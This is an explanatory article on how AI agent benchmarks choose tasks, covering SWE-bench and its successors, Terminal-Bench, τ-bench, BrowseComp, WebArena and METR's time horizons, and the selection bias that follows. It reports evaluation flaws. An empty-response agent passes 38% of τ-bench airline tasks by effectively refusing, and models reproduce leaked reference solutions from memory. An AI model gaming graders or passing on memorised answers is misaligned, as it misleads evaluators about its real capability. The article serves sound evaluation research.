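# How AI agent benchmarks choose their tasks, and what the choice leaves out

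## What a benchmark task is and how selection enters

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to AI agents to compare them and track their progress. Developers publish the scores when they release a new model. Well-known benchmarks cover programming, command-line work, web browsing and customer service. Builders scrape tasks from public records or write them by hand, then discard those that do not meet their conditions. Two common conditions are that someone already knows a solution and that a program can check the agent's result. A score therefore measures performance on the tasks that remain. How well it reflects the work people give agents depends on how much that work differs from those tasks.

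### Agents, tasks and scores

An agent is an AI model that works in steps with tools, such as a code editor, a terminal (a window for typed commands) or a browser. Unlike a plain chatbot, which takes a question and returns an answer, an agent might run a command, read the output, edit a file, and continue in this way until it ends the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, warns that mistakes can compound across these steps. It also points out that testing an agent means testing both the model and the software that feeds it instructions and executes its tool calls.

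A task consists of an instruction, an environment to work in and a way of grading the result. The grader is usually a verifier, a program (most often a set of tests) that checks whether the result passes. Builders also tend to include a reference solution (also called a "gold patch" or "oracle solution"), a known solution that the verifier accepts and the agent cannot see. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes this layout in Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 hand-made command-line tasks. Each task is a folder with a written instruction, the files for a container (a sealed-off computer environment), a test suite and an oracle solution.

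The verifier normally checks what the agent has done rather than what it says it has done. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

When every agent fails a task, the builder has to find out whether the task is hard or impossible. A reference solution that passes shows that it is possible. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend that builders supply an automatic reference solution. Anthropic adds that with the strongest models, a task that is never passed in many attempts is most often faulty. But if a benchmark admits only tasks that somebody has already solved, it excludes problems that nobody has solved.

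An agent attempts each task once or several times, and its pass rate on the task is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. The score is the average of these pass rates. If an agent passes four tasks 100%, 90%, 50% and 0% of the time, its score is 60%. Replacing the task it always fails with one it always passes raises the score to 85%, even though the agent hasn't changed. A simple average also gives every task the same weight, whether thousands of people run into the problem every day or one person met it once.

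### From a bug report to a graded task

Suppose Maria, who runs a small shop, uses a free invoicing program whose code is public. She dates an invoice 31 January, sets the payment to fall due one month later, and the program crashes. The program's developers keep their code on GitHub, a website for sharing and discussing code, where Maria can open an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. A developer can respond with a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers may merge into the program.

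Her crash becomes a graded task only if many conditions are met. Those below mostly follow the ones *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied to pull requests from twelve popular projects.

1. Maria has to report the crash. She may just type in 28 February by hand and get on with her day.
2. The benchmark builders have to be looking at this project. They prefer popular ones, which tend to have better upkeep and more tests, and an invoicing program with forty users is not popular.
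3. The maintainers have to agree on what to fix. One month after 31 January could mean 28 February or 3 March, and if they cannot settle it, the issue stays open. They may also close it as a duplicate, or because the program runs fine on their own computers.
4. Somebody has to write a fix, and the maintainers have to merge it.
5. The record has to tie the fix to Maria's issue. A developer who repairs the date code in passing, while working on something else, may leave no such link.
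6. The pull request has to change the project's tests as well as its code.
7. At least one test has to fail before the fix and pass after it, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. If the new test only tries dates in March, it passes both times and shows nothing about the crash.
8. The old version of the program has to install and run without errors on the builders' machines, perhaps years later.

Reviewers may still remove Maria's task if they find her description too vague. Builders may also drop tasks that are too easy for current models. *OmniStepBench* (2026), for example, draws 233 tasks from 22 existing benchmarks. Its builders first removed every task for which they could not define a reliable scorer. They then removed the single-step tasks that Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, solved in all three attempts. Where a source had labelled its tasks by difficulty, they also kept only the medium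 and hard ones.

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 555 submissions that reviewers rejected. Agents had failed many of them, so the rejects were not mostly easy tasks. The reviewers' reasons included ambiguity, faulty verifiers, duplication and results that changed from run to run.

These conditions are reasonable, since a builder who kept Maria's report while the maintainers were still arguing over the due date would have no agreed result to grade against. But they favour certain problems. A crash with one obvious right answer presumably gets a fix and a test sooner than a complaint that the date menu is confusing. GitHub's documentation lists asking questions and giving feedback on features among the uses of an issue, and many of those issues never lead to a code change. Maintainers still have to deal with them, along with duplicates and crashes that nobody can reproduce.

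### The same problem in a telephone survey

In survey statistics, the target population is everyone a claim is meant to cover. For a claim about an agent, it is all the tasks the claim is about. The sampling frame is the list the sample comes from, and the inclusion probability is the chance that a given member of the population ends up in the sample.

A health survey that dials only landlines omits people without a landline from its frame, so their inclusion probability is zero. In the second half of 2023, 76.0% of American adults lived in a home with a mobile phone and no landline, according to *Wireless Substitution* (Blumberg and Luke, 2024), a release from the US National Center for Health Statistics. These adults are more likely to smoke and less likely to have health insurance than the people the survey reaches.

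Suppose 10% of adults with a landline smoke, and 14% of those without. The landline survey would give a figure of 10%, while the true figure is about 13%. This three-point gap is a selection effect, meaning it comes entirely from who could get into the sample. Dialling ten times as many landlines would only make the 10% more precise. Leaving people out distorts a result only when they would have answered differently, so a survey about birthdays would probably have no gap worth mentioning, since people with and without landlines are born in much the same months.

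For a claim such as "this agent can fix the bugs that users report", the target population is all reported bugs. If the frame is merged pull requests from a dozen projects, a bug without a merged fix has no chance of being selected. The selection effect is the difference between the agent's score on the chosen tasks and the score it would get on the whole population. Its size depends on how many tasks the filters remove and how differently the agent performs on them. Its direction is not obvious in advance, because leaving out vague requests probably raises the score, while leaving out tasks that models already solve lowers it.

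Statisticians can check a landline frame against a better one. Blumberg and Luke know how many adults have no landline because their figures come from a survey that interviews people in person. Benchmark builders can't make a similar check because there is no comparable register of all the work that people might give to an agent. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey paper on agents for professional work, says that tasks taken from real requests preserve the real objects of the work, but that which tasks they cover still depends on the data source and the filtering.

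### Broken, leaked and unrepresentative

A score can be misleading for other reasons, and two of them are easy to confuse with selection.

Broken tasks produce wrong grades. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked by hand. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of them, in which reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4%. One task's tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The auditors picked tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks they found mean that at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. A later audit, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated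 that about 30% of the tasks are broken in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark meant to improve on Verified.

Misgrading can also inflate an agent's score. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, and it passed 38% of them. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent got credit for refusing them when it had done nothing.

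A leaked task is one whose answer the model saw in training. When OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5.2 a snippet of one task description, the model produced the exact reference solution. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another task when given only the task's identification number. A leak can also help a model pass a broken task. The hidden tests of one task require a parameter named `edit_only` that the problem statement does not ask for, so a model could write a good fix and still fail. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on that task shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

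A set of tasks can be unrepresentative even when every task in it is sound. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks with clear instructions, fair tests and no leaked answers, but its builder admitted only problems with a known solution and a test. Its scores give no direct evidence about requests that lack either. Nobody could discover this by inspecting the tasks one at a time, because the problem is which tasks are missing. The benchmark could still meet the two criteria Zhu and colleagues give for rigor: an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability in question, and a positive grade means real success.

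Repairing broken tasks can make a set less representative. OpenAI notes that people wrote the issues and pull requests on GitHub to work together, often through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and that these do not always combine into a clean test. Deleting vague tasks makes the grading fairer, but it also makes the benchmark less like the way people actually ask for things.

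### What rests on the scores

Not every benchmark is designed to be representative. Jimenez and colleagues say that a good benchmark needs tasks that are too hard for existing models and answers that are easy to verify. Those are sensible aims for measuring progress, and they are mostly sufficient for a researcher who only wants to know whether this year's model beats last year's on the same tasks.

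Benchmark scores also matter outside research. OpenAI says its capability measurements inform decisions about deployment and safety, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. The tasks missing from a benchmark matter a great deal for such decisions. A set without easy tasks can make an agent look weaker than it will be in use, and a set in which every task has a solution cannot show what the agent does when there is none. Anthropic recommends automated tests to anyone building agents, but says they can create "false confidence" when they do not match real usage.

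Readers outside the field go further and treat benchmark results as statements about jobs. *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), published in July by the business news site PYMNTS, reports on a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, on which agents completed about one task in four. Its headline applies that result to real jobs, which is safe only if the benchmark's tasks resemble a fair sample of the tasks in people's jobs. It would be just as hasty to conclude that agents can now do four fifths of a programmer's work because the best models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

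## Tasks scraped from resolved GitHub issues

SWE-bench set the pattern for most later coding benchmarks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that fix software problems, found 849 papers that cite it. SWE-bench's builders made tasks from fixes that developers had already written, rather than writing problems themselves. The bug report became the instruction, the code before the fix became the environment, the developers' own tests became the verifier, and the fix became the reference solution. Every task is solvable by construction, because only problems with a reference solution entered the benchmark.

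### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues started with the 100 most downloaded packages on PyPI, the public repository for Python code, and chose twelve projects, including the website-building framework Django, the charting program Matplotlib and the algebra program SymPy. Together, the twelve projects had 93,139 pull requests.

A script kept pull requests that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed a test file. It identified the issue by searching the title, description and commit messages (developers' short notes on each saved change) for a phrase such as "fixes #24". It identified test changes by looking for edited files with a word like "test" in their path. This left 11,407 candidates, or 12% of the pull requests.

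To get the old code running, the builders then worked out by hand which version of Python and which supporting packages each release of each project needed. They installed the code, added the new tests from the pull request and ran them, then applied the developers' fix and ran them again. If any step failed, they dropped the candidate, and this alone removed about half. They also dropped tasks whose tests called a function or class that the fix had introduced, although some got through, such as the `get_annotation` task that OpenAI's auditors found. Finally, they required each task to have at least one fail-to-pass test. That left 2,294 tasks, a fifth of the candidates and 2.5% of the pull requests.

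The yield varied a lot from project to project:

| Project | Pull requests | Merged, linked to an issue, with test changes | Final tasks | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 5.0% |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 | 3.2% |
| Requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 | 1.9% |
| Matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 | 1.1% |
| Flask | 2,434 | 107 | 11 | 0.5% |
| All twelve | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 | 2.5% |

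Django supplied 18% of the pull requests but 37% of the tasks. Matplotlib had nearly the same number of pull requests, yet Django has more than four times as many tasks. A Django pull request was about eleven times as likely to become a task as one from Flask, a smaller tool for building websites. Django and SymPy together account for more than half of the benchmark, so an agent's score depends heavily on how well it handles those two projects. Django's large share was unplanned and presumably came from habits such as how carefully a project's developers cite issue numbers and write tests.

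Most of these tasks are small. The median fix changes about 15 lines, and the changes are usually within a single function. The median task has one fail-to-pass test. A median of 51 other tests, which passed before the fix, check that the agent has not broken anything else.

### What the filters remove

The count of 93,139 includes only pull requests, so it already leaves out many problems. Issues that maintainers closed as duplicates, misunderstandings or too minor to fix usually have no pull request, and neither do issues that nobody has worked out how to solve. An agent that took over a project's issue list would soon encounter such issues.

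Keeping only merged pull requests removes fixes that the maintainers rejected or the author abandoned. This is sensible, since a rejected fix would make a poor reference solution. But it also removes any bug for which the maintainers rejected every proposed fix, and such bugs are probably harder or more disputed than most.

The requirement for tests excludes much ordinary maintenance. Developers who correct documentation, adjust a configuration file or tidy a page's layout often have no reason to write a test. Performance work can be excluded even when tests exist. If a change makes a function return the right answer in two seconds instead of ten, the function's tests may well have passed before the change, so there is no fail-to-pass test. Other researchers have built separate benchmarks for some of this work. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey,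 lists one of them, SWE-Perf, with 140 performance tasks from nine projects. Jimenez and colleagues dropped the test requirement when they collected examples for training a model, where they did not need to grade anything. They report that this gave them a much larger set, of 19,000 examples from 37 other projects.

The rule against new names probably excludes a larger share of feature requests than of bug reports, because new features usually add functions while bug fixes usually change existing ones. Among the labels that projects had attached to the issues in SWE-bench, 442 mark a bug and 167 a feature. These counts are weak evidence, since projects may receive more bug reports to begin with, and most labels (such as "help wanted") don't give the issue's type.

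The 2.5% is the share of pull requests that became tasks, not the share of reported problems. Many pull requests are routine upkeep that answers no issue, so discarding them loses no reported problem, while many issues never get a pull request. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, provide the issue count needed to work out the share of issues for a much larger collection. They began with about 10 million pull requests and 6 million issues from 32,000 Python projects, and applied filters similar to those of SWE-bench. Before they tried to install anything, they had about 153,400 candidates, or one for every 39 issues. After installation and test runs, they had 21,336 tasks, or one for every 280 issues.

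Even these figures don't show how many of the reported problems had a usable fix, because a developer may have fixed an issue without saying so.

### Fixes that nobody linked to a report

Software researchers ran into this problem in the 2000s, when they were trying to predict where bugs would turn up next. Their datasets matched past bug reports with the code changes that fixed them, so a fix could be included only if someone had recorded which report it belonged to. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) examined the history of several projects to see whether the linked fixes were a fair sample of all fixes, and found "strong evidence of systematic bias". After studying how biased data affected prediction methods, they concluded that the bias threatens both the models researchers build on such data and the general claims they test with it.

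Nguyen, Adams and Hassan (2010) report in *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* that researchers of the time used rules of thumb to decide which issues were bug reports and which code belonged to them, because the records often lacked explicit links. SWE-bench uses a similar rule when it searches for text such as "fixes #24". Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, consider such text matching brittle and use a more robust version for their own benchmark. A better rule can recover fixes whose authors mentioned the issue in an unusual way, but it still misses fixes whose authors never mentioned it.

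The size of the bias in 2009 is a poor guide to its size now, because links are probably more complete than they used to be. GitHub closes an issue automatically when maintainers merge a pull request marked as fixing it, so developers have a reason to write the link down. Still, when Badertdinov and colleagues matched pull requests to issues, that step alone removed about 95% of the pull requests. An unknown share of these fixed a problem that a user had reported.

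### Larger pools of projects

SWE-bench covers only twelve projects, largely because installing old software by hand is slow. A program usually depends on dozens of other packages, and an old version may not run if those packages have changed. Later benchmarks have used language models to do the installation, which lets them draw on thousands of projects.

For SWE-rebench, a model reads a project's setup files, writes a list of installation commands, and revises them if they produce errors. Badertdinov and colleagues got at least one task running in 31% of the projects they tried this on, and their 21,336 tasks come from 3,468 projects. A second model labels each task for difficulty, issue clarity and test quality, so that users can filter the tasks themselves. The clarity label is of little use. It agreed with human reviewers on 79% of 413 test cases, but the reviewers had put 80% of those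 cases in the clearer group, so labeling every issue clear would have worked just as well.

For SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues wanted recent tasks, so they used only issues opened since January 2024. They found 8,577 Python projects with more than 1,000 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark) and kept the 2,609 that had plenty of activity and an open licence. An agent set up each task in its own container, with access only to package versions that existed at the time of the issue. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects.

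Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, included less popular projects. They started with the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages and found 3,800 distinct projects with a suitable licence. Of these, 2,377 had at least one merged pull request that resolved an issue and changed a test file. Their setup program worked on 514 of those. They took up to ten pull requests from each, and after the test runs they had 885 tasks from 366 projects, which became SWEE-Bench. Its median project has 365 GitHub stars, compared with 16,000 for SWE-bench. They also built SWA-Bench, with 535 tasks from 44 applications, because SWE-bench's tasks come from libraries (code that other programs use) and many programmers work on applications.

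All three pipelines lose a large share of their candidates at installation, and they lose some kinds of project more than others. Vergopoulos and colleagues inspected five failures from SWA-Bench. In three of them, the only documented way to run the tests was inside containers, which their program could not handle. The program also rejects a setup unless at least 95% of the project's tests pass, which rules out projects where too many tests were already failing. Badertdinov and colleagues tried their method on 18 tasks, each from a different SWE-bench project, and it worked on 8. One cause was that it could not always read the results of projects with their own testing systems, such as Django. So the automated methods tend to lose the kind of project that supplies over a third of SWE-bench. The projects they add are mostly smaller. The average SWEE-Bench project has 77 files, while the average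 SWE-bench task comes from a project with about 1,500.

The method also works outside Python. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (Xiang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Rust, a language popular for software that has to be fast and secure. About 80,000 merged pull requests from 87 projects yielded 1,040 candidates, and 500 tasks from 34 projects remained after a manual check. One filter changed because a Rust program has to compile before it can run, and a test that calls a missing function stops it from compiling. Xiang and colleagues count this as a failed test, so a fix that adds the function can qualify. SWE-bench's builders would have excluded such a task. In the Rust version, human reviewers have to notice when an agent would need to guess the function's name.

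### Bigger fixes and harder scores

Drawing on more projects also changed the tasks. Vergopoulos and colleagues found that the average fix in SWE-bench changes 41 lines in 1.66 files, and the average fix in SWEE-Bench 170 lines in 3.26 files. The builders' own figures for the other benchmarks point the same way, though they may not all count lines alike (Jimenez and colleagues put SWE-bench at 33):

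| Benchmark | Tasks | Projects | Average fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 12 | 33 lines in 1.7 files |
| SWE-bench-Live | 1,319 | 93 | 103 lines in 3.3 files |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 3,468 | 142 lines in 3.5 files |
| SWEE-Bench | 885 | 366 | 170 lines in 3.3 files |

A few very large changes can raise the average size, but the median size also differs, at about 15 lines for SWE-bench, 24 for SWE-bench-Live and 37 for SWE-rebench.

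Agents do worse on large fixes. On SWE-bench-Live, the best agent that Zhang and colleagues tested solved 48% of the tasks that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, but under 10% of those that needed changes to three or more files or over 100 lines. SWEE-Bench has larger fixes than SWE-bench, yet an agent running on GPT-4o scored almost the same on both, with 15.1% on SWEE-Bench and 16.6% on SWE-bench. Only SWA-Bench was clearly harder, at 10.2%. Perhaps the smaller projects in SWEE-Bench are easier to search, which would make up for the larger fixes. These scores also come from 2024 models that failed most of the tasks on all three benchmarks, so a stronger model might show a different pattern.

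SWE-bench-Live found a much larger gap. With identical settings, the same agent and model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified, the hand-checked subset, and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench. When they split their own tasks by origin to test this, the agent solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the rest, even though the SWE-bench projects are larger. This four-point gap fits their suspicion, but it could easily be chance with only 216 tasks in one group, and it is small beside the 24-point gap they set out to explain. Leaked answers, larger fixes and the hand-checking of Verified may each account for some of the remainder.

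*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) departs furthest from the original method. Its tasks do not have to start from an issue. Deng and colleagues look for two consecutive saved versions of a project where the newer one resolves a problem, and people then write the task description from whatever discussion and notes exist. They add a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names that the tests use. The benchmark can therefore include fixes that nobody linked to a report, and features that introduce new names. However, the writers base the requirements on the tests and the finished fix, so the agent gets information that the original developer may not have had. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure how well a model carries out a detailed request, not how well it copes with a vague one.

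SWE-bench Pro also excludes edits of one to ten lines as trivial, because 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines. The average fix in Pro changes 107 lines across 4.1 files. This makes the benchmark harder, as intended, but an agent's score on Pro doesn't measure how well it makes short fixes, which are a real part of a programmer's work. No single project may supply more than 100 of the 1,865 tasks, so Pro depends far less on any one project than SWE-bench does on Django.

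Of SWE-Bench Pro's 41 projects, 18 are private code that the builders bought from startups and could not have scraped from GitHub. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of these commercial ones. Company code may be far harder, but much of the gap could come from differences in how the researchers ran the models, since an earlier best score on the public tasks was only 23.3%.

### Why builders scrape

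Despite these gaps, scraped tasks have advantages that are hard to get any other way. Somebody ran into each bug and reported it to the project's developers, with no thought of testing an AI model, and the maintainers judged the fix good enough to use. A benchmark builder who invents bugs has to guess what goes wrong in practice.

These tasks are also plentiful and take little work to produce once the pipeline works. Zhang and colleagues point out that 68 expert annotators took about a year to build the 1,632 tasks in Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages. SWE-rebench has thirteen times as many tasks, with no manual work on individual ones.

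Because every issue has a date, builders can restrict a test to issues opened after a model's training data ends, so the model cannot have seen the answer. Dates also let researchers check for leaks. Vergopoulos and colleagues found that an agent running on GPT-4o solved 12.2% of the SWA-Bench tasks from before the model's cutoff and 7.2% of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorized some of the popular projects. The two figures were 15.4% and 15.2% on SWEE-Bench, which uses lesser-known projects.

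New tasks, though, appear only as fast as people report and fix bugs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, cite this as a reason to create artificial tasks instead. Existing tasks are also becoming too easy for agents. Four of the smaller, cheaper models tested in the paper scored between 69.6% and 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified. To create new tasks, the researchers trained a model on 13,407 real fixes in reverse, so that it learned to break working code. Three software engineers then compared the artificial bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified and judged which they would be more likely to meet at work. With the better version of the method, they picked the artificial bug 61.2% of the time. But the training fixes came from SWE-rebench, SWE-bench-Live and two similar collections, so the model learned only from the kinds of bug that scraping pipelines let through.

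## Tasks written by people with a known solution

Much of the work people might give an agent leaves no public record for a script to collect. Airlines don't publish their conversations with customers, and people rarely open a GitHub issue before repairing a server or searching for an obscure fact. To test agents on such work, benchmark builders write the tasks themselves or pay others to do it. The writer can pick any subject but must also provide a way to grade the result, which is easiest when the writer already has the answer. As a result, nearly all authored tasks are guaranteed to be solvable, just like the scraped ones.

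### A solution in every folder

Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks. Bercovich (2026) recalls in *Good Benchmarks*, a guide for people who write such tasks, that most of Terminal-Bench's first tasks were things a contributor had once had to do at work. The contributors were practising engineers and people with master's degrees or doctorates, and most of them wrote only one or two tasks.

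Suppose a task writer once spent an afternoon finding out why a web server kept dropping connections. She recreates the broken server in a container, writes a short instruction, adds tests that send the server a few hundred requests, and includes the commands that fix it. Two control runs then check the task without an AI model. The tests must pass after the first run, which applies her fix, and fail after the second, which does nothing. If her tests checked only that the server was running, they would also pass after the second run, exposing the mistake.

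*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* points out that a passing reference solution shows that one route works, but the tests might still reject other correct fixes. Confirming that the tests reject a run that does nothing rules out only the crudest loophole. Some submissions fail even the reference solution check. Of 125 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 3 record that no agent had honestly passed, 14 had a broken reference solution.

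Besides the two control runs, Bercovich asks that a program be able to grade the task almost without error, and that two experts who read the description be able to write tests that agree with each other. He would reject "make this game more fun" because grading it is subjective. He also rules out tasks that rely on live external services, since a task has to behave the same way on every run. These rules exclude a good deal of ordinary work, such as adjusting a web page until the client likes it, or finding out why a supplier's site has stopped accepting orders.

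The guide accepts either a finished solution or a convincing argument that the task is solvable, which in principle leaves room for problems that nobody has solved yet. But Bercovich expects the task's author to be able to give every step from the instruction to the verified answer, and he wants a reviewer who could solve the task too. An unsolved problem probably wouldn't meet both conditions.

Knowing the answer also makes it easy to write an unfair task. The engineer with the faulty server knows which setting was wrong, so her reference solution might go straight to it. Bercovich wants the solution to first run the commands that would reveal the fault, because otherwise the task may depend on something an agent can't find out. Her tests can also be unfair if she builds them around her own fix. Bercovich suggests temporarily adding hints to the instruction, including the method to use.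 If an agent still fails with the hints, the tests are worth checking.

Some task writers also try to make tasks difficult by deleting words from a working instruction until agents fail. Bercovich says this makes the task vague without making it hard, and he is right that such a task is a poor test of skill. But he also observes that very few people write a page of precise requirements before giving work to an agent, so the vagueness that reviewers remove is common in practice.

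*TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do, and that high scores may not show competence at routine terminal work. This criticism applies less to the early Terminal-Bench tasks, which were based on problems somebody had faced. But a contributor writing only one task will presumably choose a bug that took all afternoon over the many small chores of the same week, and Bercovich's guide requires tasks to be difficult.

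### A customer with one correct ending

Customer service is harder to turn into a task with a known solution, because the agent has to find out what the customer wants and the conversation can go many ways. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by using two invented businesses, an online shop and an airline, and grading only how the conversation ends. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The shop also has a written policy and tools that the agent can use to look up and change records. There are 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline.

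A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. In the script, she wants whichever saves more money if she can have only the return or the exchange, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the final database shows the return of the water bottle and no other change, and if the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64, however the rest of the conversation went.

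To make sure that only one ending was possible, Yao and colleagues wrote a script, then repeatedly ran an agent on it, read the conversation and tightened the wording. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task with a low success rate. If the script had not mentioned money, Davis might have chosen the return in one run and the exchange in the next, and the grader would have marked one of them wrong. Allowing only one ending makes the grading reliable, but it leaves out customers who haven't decided what they want or who would be happy with any of several solutions.

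Yao and colleagues chose retail and airlines partly because they could make up the data and rules from common sense. They left medicine, tax and law for more capable agents. Even in the retail tasks, the grader misses some errors. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without asking Davis to confirm breaks the policy but still passes.

A fixed ending makes it possible to repeat a task many times and measure how reliable an agent is. Yao and colleagues defined pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If the agent succeeded in *c* out of *n* attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* attempts. An agent with six successes in eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75%, but its pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of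 about 25%.

### Questions written from the answer

BrowseComp is OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions for agents that search the web. The question writers chose a fact as the answer, then wrote a question that made it "hard to find but easy to verify" (InfoQ, 2025), usually by combining several clues that each fit many things.

A writer might start from a small museum she has read about and ask for the name of a museum that opened in a former railway station, was founded by a trained dentist and closed within ten years. Anyone who has the name can check these clues in a few minutes, but finding it from the clues alone may mean going through hundreds of museums.

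The writers also checked that the answer did not appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes, and kept only those that several OpenAI models had failed to answer correctly. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) lists entertainment, science, history, politics and geography among the subjects.

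Starting from the answer guarantees that one exists, that it is short and that somebody has already come across it, although the writer of the museum question can't be sure that no other museum fits. People who search for information at work don't have these assurances. A doctor who wants to know whether anyone has tried a certain drug in children may find a clear answer, three conflicting ones or nothing. No writer could produce the doctor's question by working backwards from a fact, because the doctor doesn't know at the start whether there is a fact to find.

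### Tasks for prepared websites and desktops

*WebArena* (2023) tests agents on working copies of several kinds of website: a shop, a forum, a map, a code-sharing site and a content management system. Because the copies run on the researchers' machines, an agent can place orders and delete posts without harming anyone. According to *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), the task writers explored the sites for a few minutes and then thought up things to do there. The researchers wanted complex, creative requests and encouraged the writers to add unusual conditions, as in "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one".

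The writers first made templates with gaps to fill. For example, a template for finding the total spent at the shop in a given month could produce a different task for each month. The 241 templates produced 812 tasks, between three and four per template on average, so the benchmark has much less variety than 812 separately written tasks would have.

Someone who has browsed a shop's website for a few minutes will think of different tasks from someone who has run it for years. *WebChoreArena* (2025) suggests how much the tasks also depend on the writers' instructions. Its builders used four of the kinds of site in WebArena and followed the same procedure, but they asked for tedious chores, which they considered common in real life and largely underrepresented in WebArena. Ten of the paper's authors wrote 117 new task templates. They tried to avoid vague wording because they had seen agents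 give reasonable answers to WebArena's vaguer requests and be marked as failing. Three people per site then checked that the tasks could be solved.

OSWorld extends the approach to desktop computers. Each task begins in a virtual machine with certain files in place and certain programs open, and a script written for that task inspects the machine at the end. Except for a small number of deliberately impossible tasks in both WebArena and OSWorld, someone has worked out the correct final state or answer in advance.

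### What builders gain by writing tasks

Some benchmark builders now prefer to write new software tasks, even though GitHub has millions of records of bugs. The company Datacurve did this for DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Its writers devise a change to an existing project, write the code for it and write a program that grades other attempts.

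The main benefit of writing new tasks is protection against leaked solutions. Nobody adds the reference solutions to the projects, so a model cannot learn them from a project's public history, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that agents work on the tasks without internet access. Grading can also improve. DeepSWE's verifiers check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation, which should prevent cases like the SWE-bench task whose tests call a function the issue never mentions. Builders can also choose how to spread tasks across projects. The median DeepSWE project supplies one task, according to a conference report by AI Engineer (2026), whereas Django alone supplies over a third of SWE-bench.

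But DeepSWE's tasks lack the evidence of real use that scraped tasks have, because no maintainer has accepted these changes and perhaps no user would have asked for them. Known solutions can fail here too. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside check, reports that some reference solutions fail their own verifiers even when run alone. The cause could be faulty tasks, unstable tests or software that has changed since the builders set it up.

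Writing tasks is also slow. *SWE-at-Scale* lists the cost of writing and validating tasks among the limits on their supply. Bercovich says that some Terminal-Bench tasks took months and well over forty hours of work between author and reviewer. At forty hours each, 113 tasks would take one person more than two years of full-time work. A mistaken idea of what people need is therefore slow to correct, because the builder can't produce new tasks by running a script over more projects.

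### How METR measures task length

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has used authored tasks to measure how long a job an agent can complete. "Long" here refers to the time a person would need. The 50% time horizon that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. They fit this curve to each agent's results:

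*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the agent's time horizon. *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%. METR works out *h* and *β* from the agent's attempts, but *t* has to come from people.

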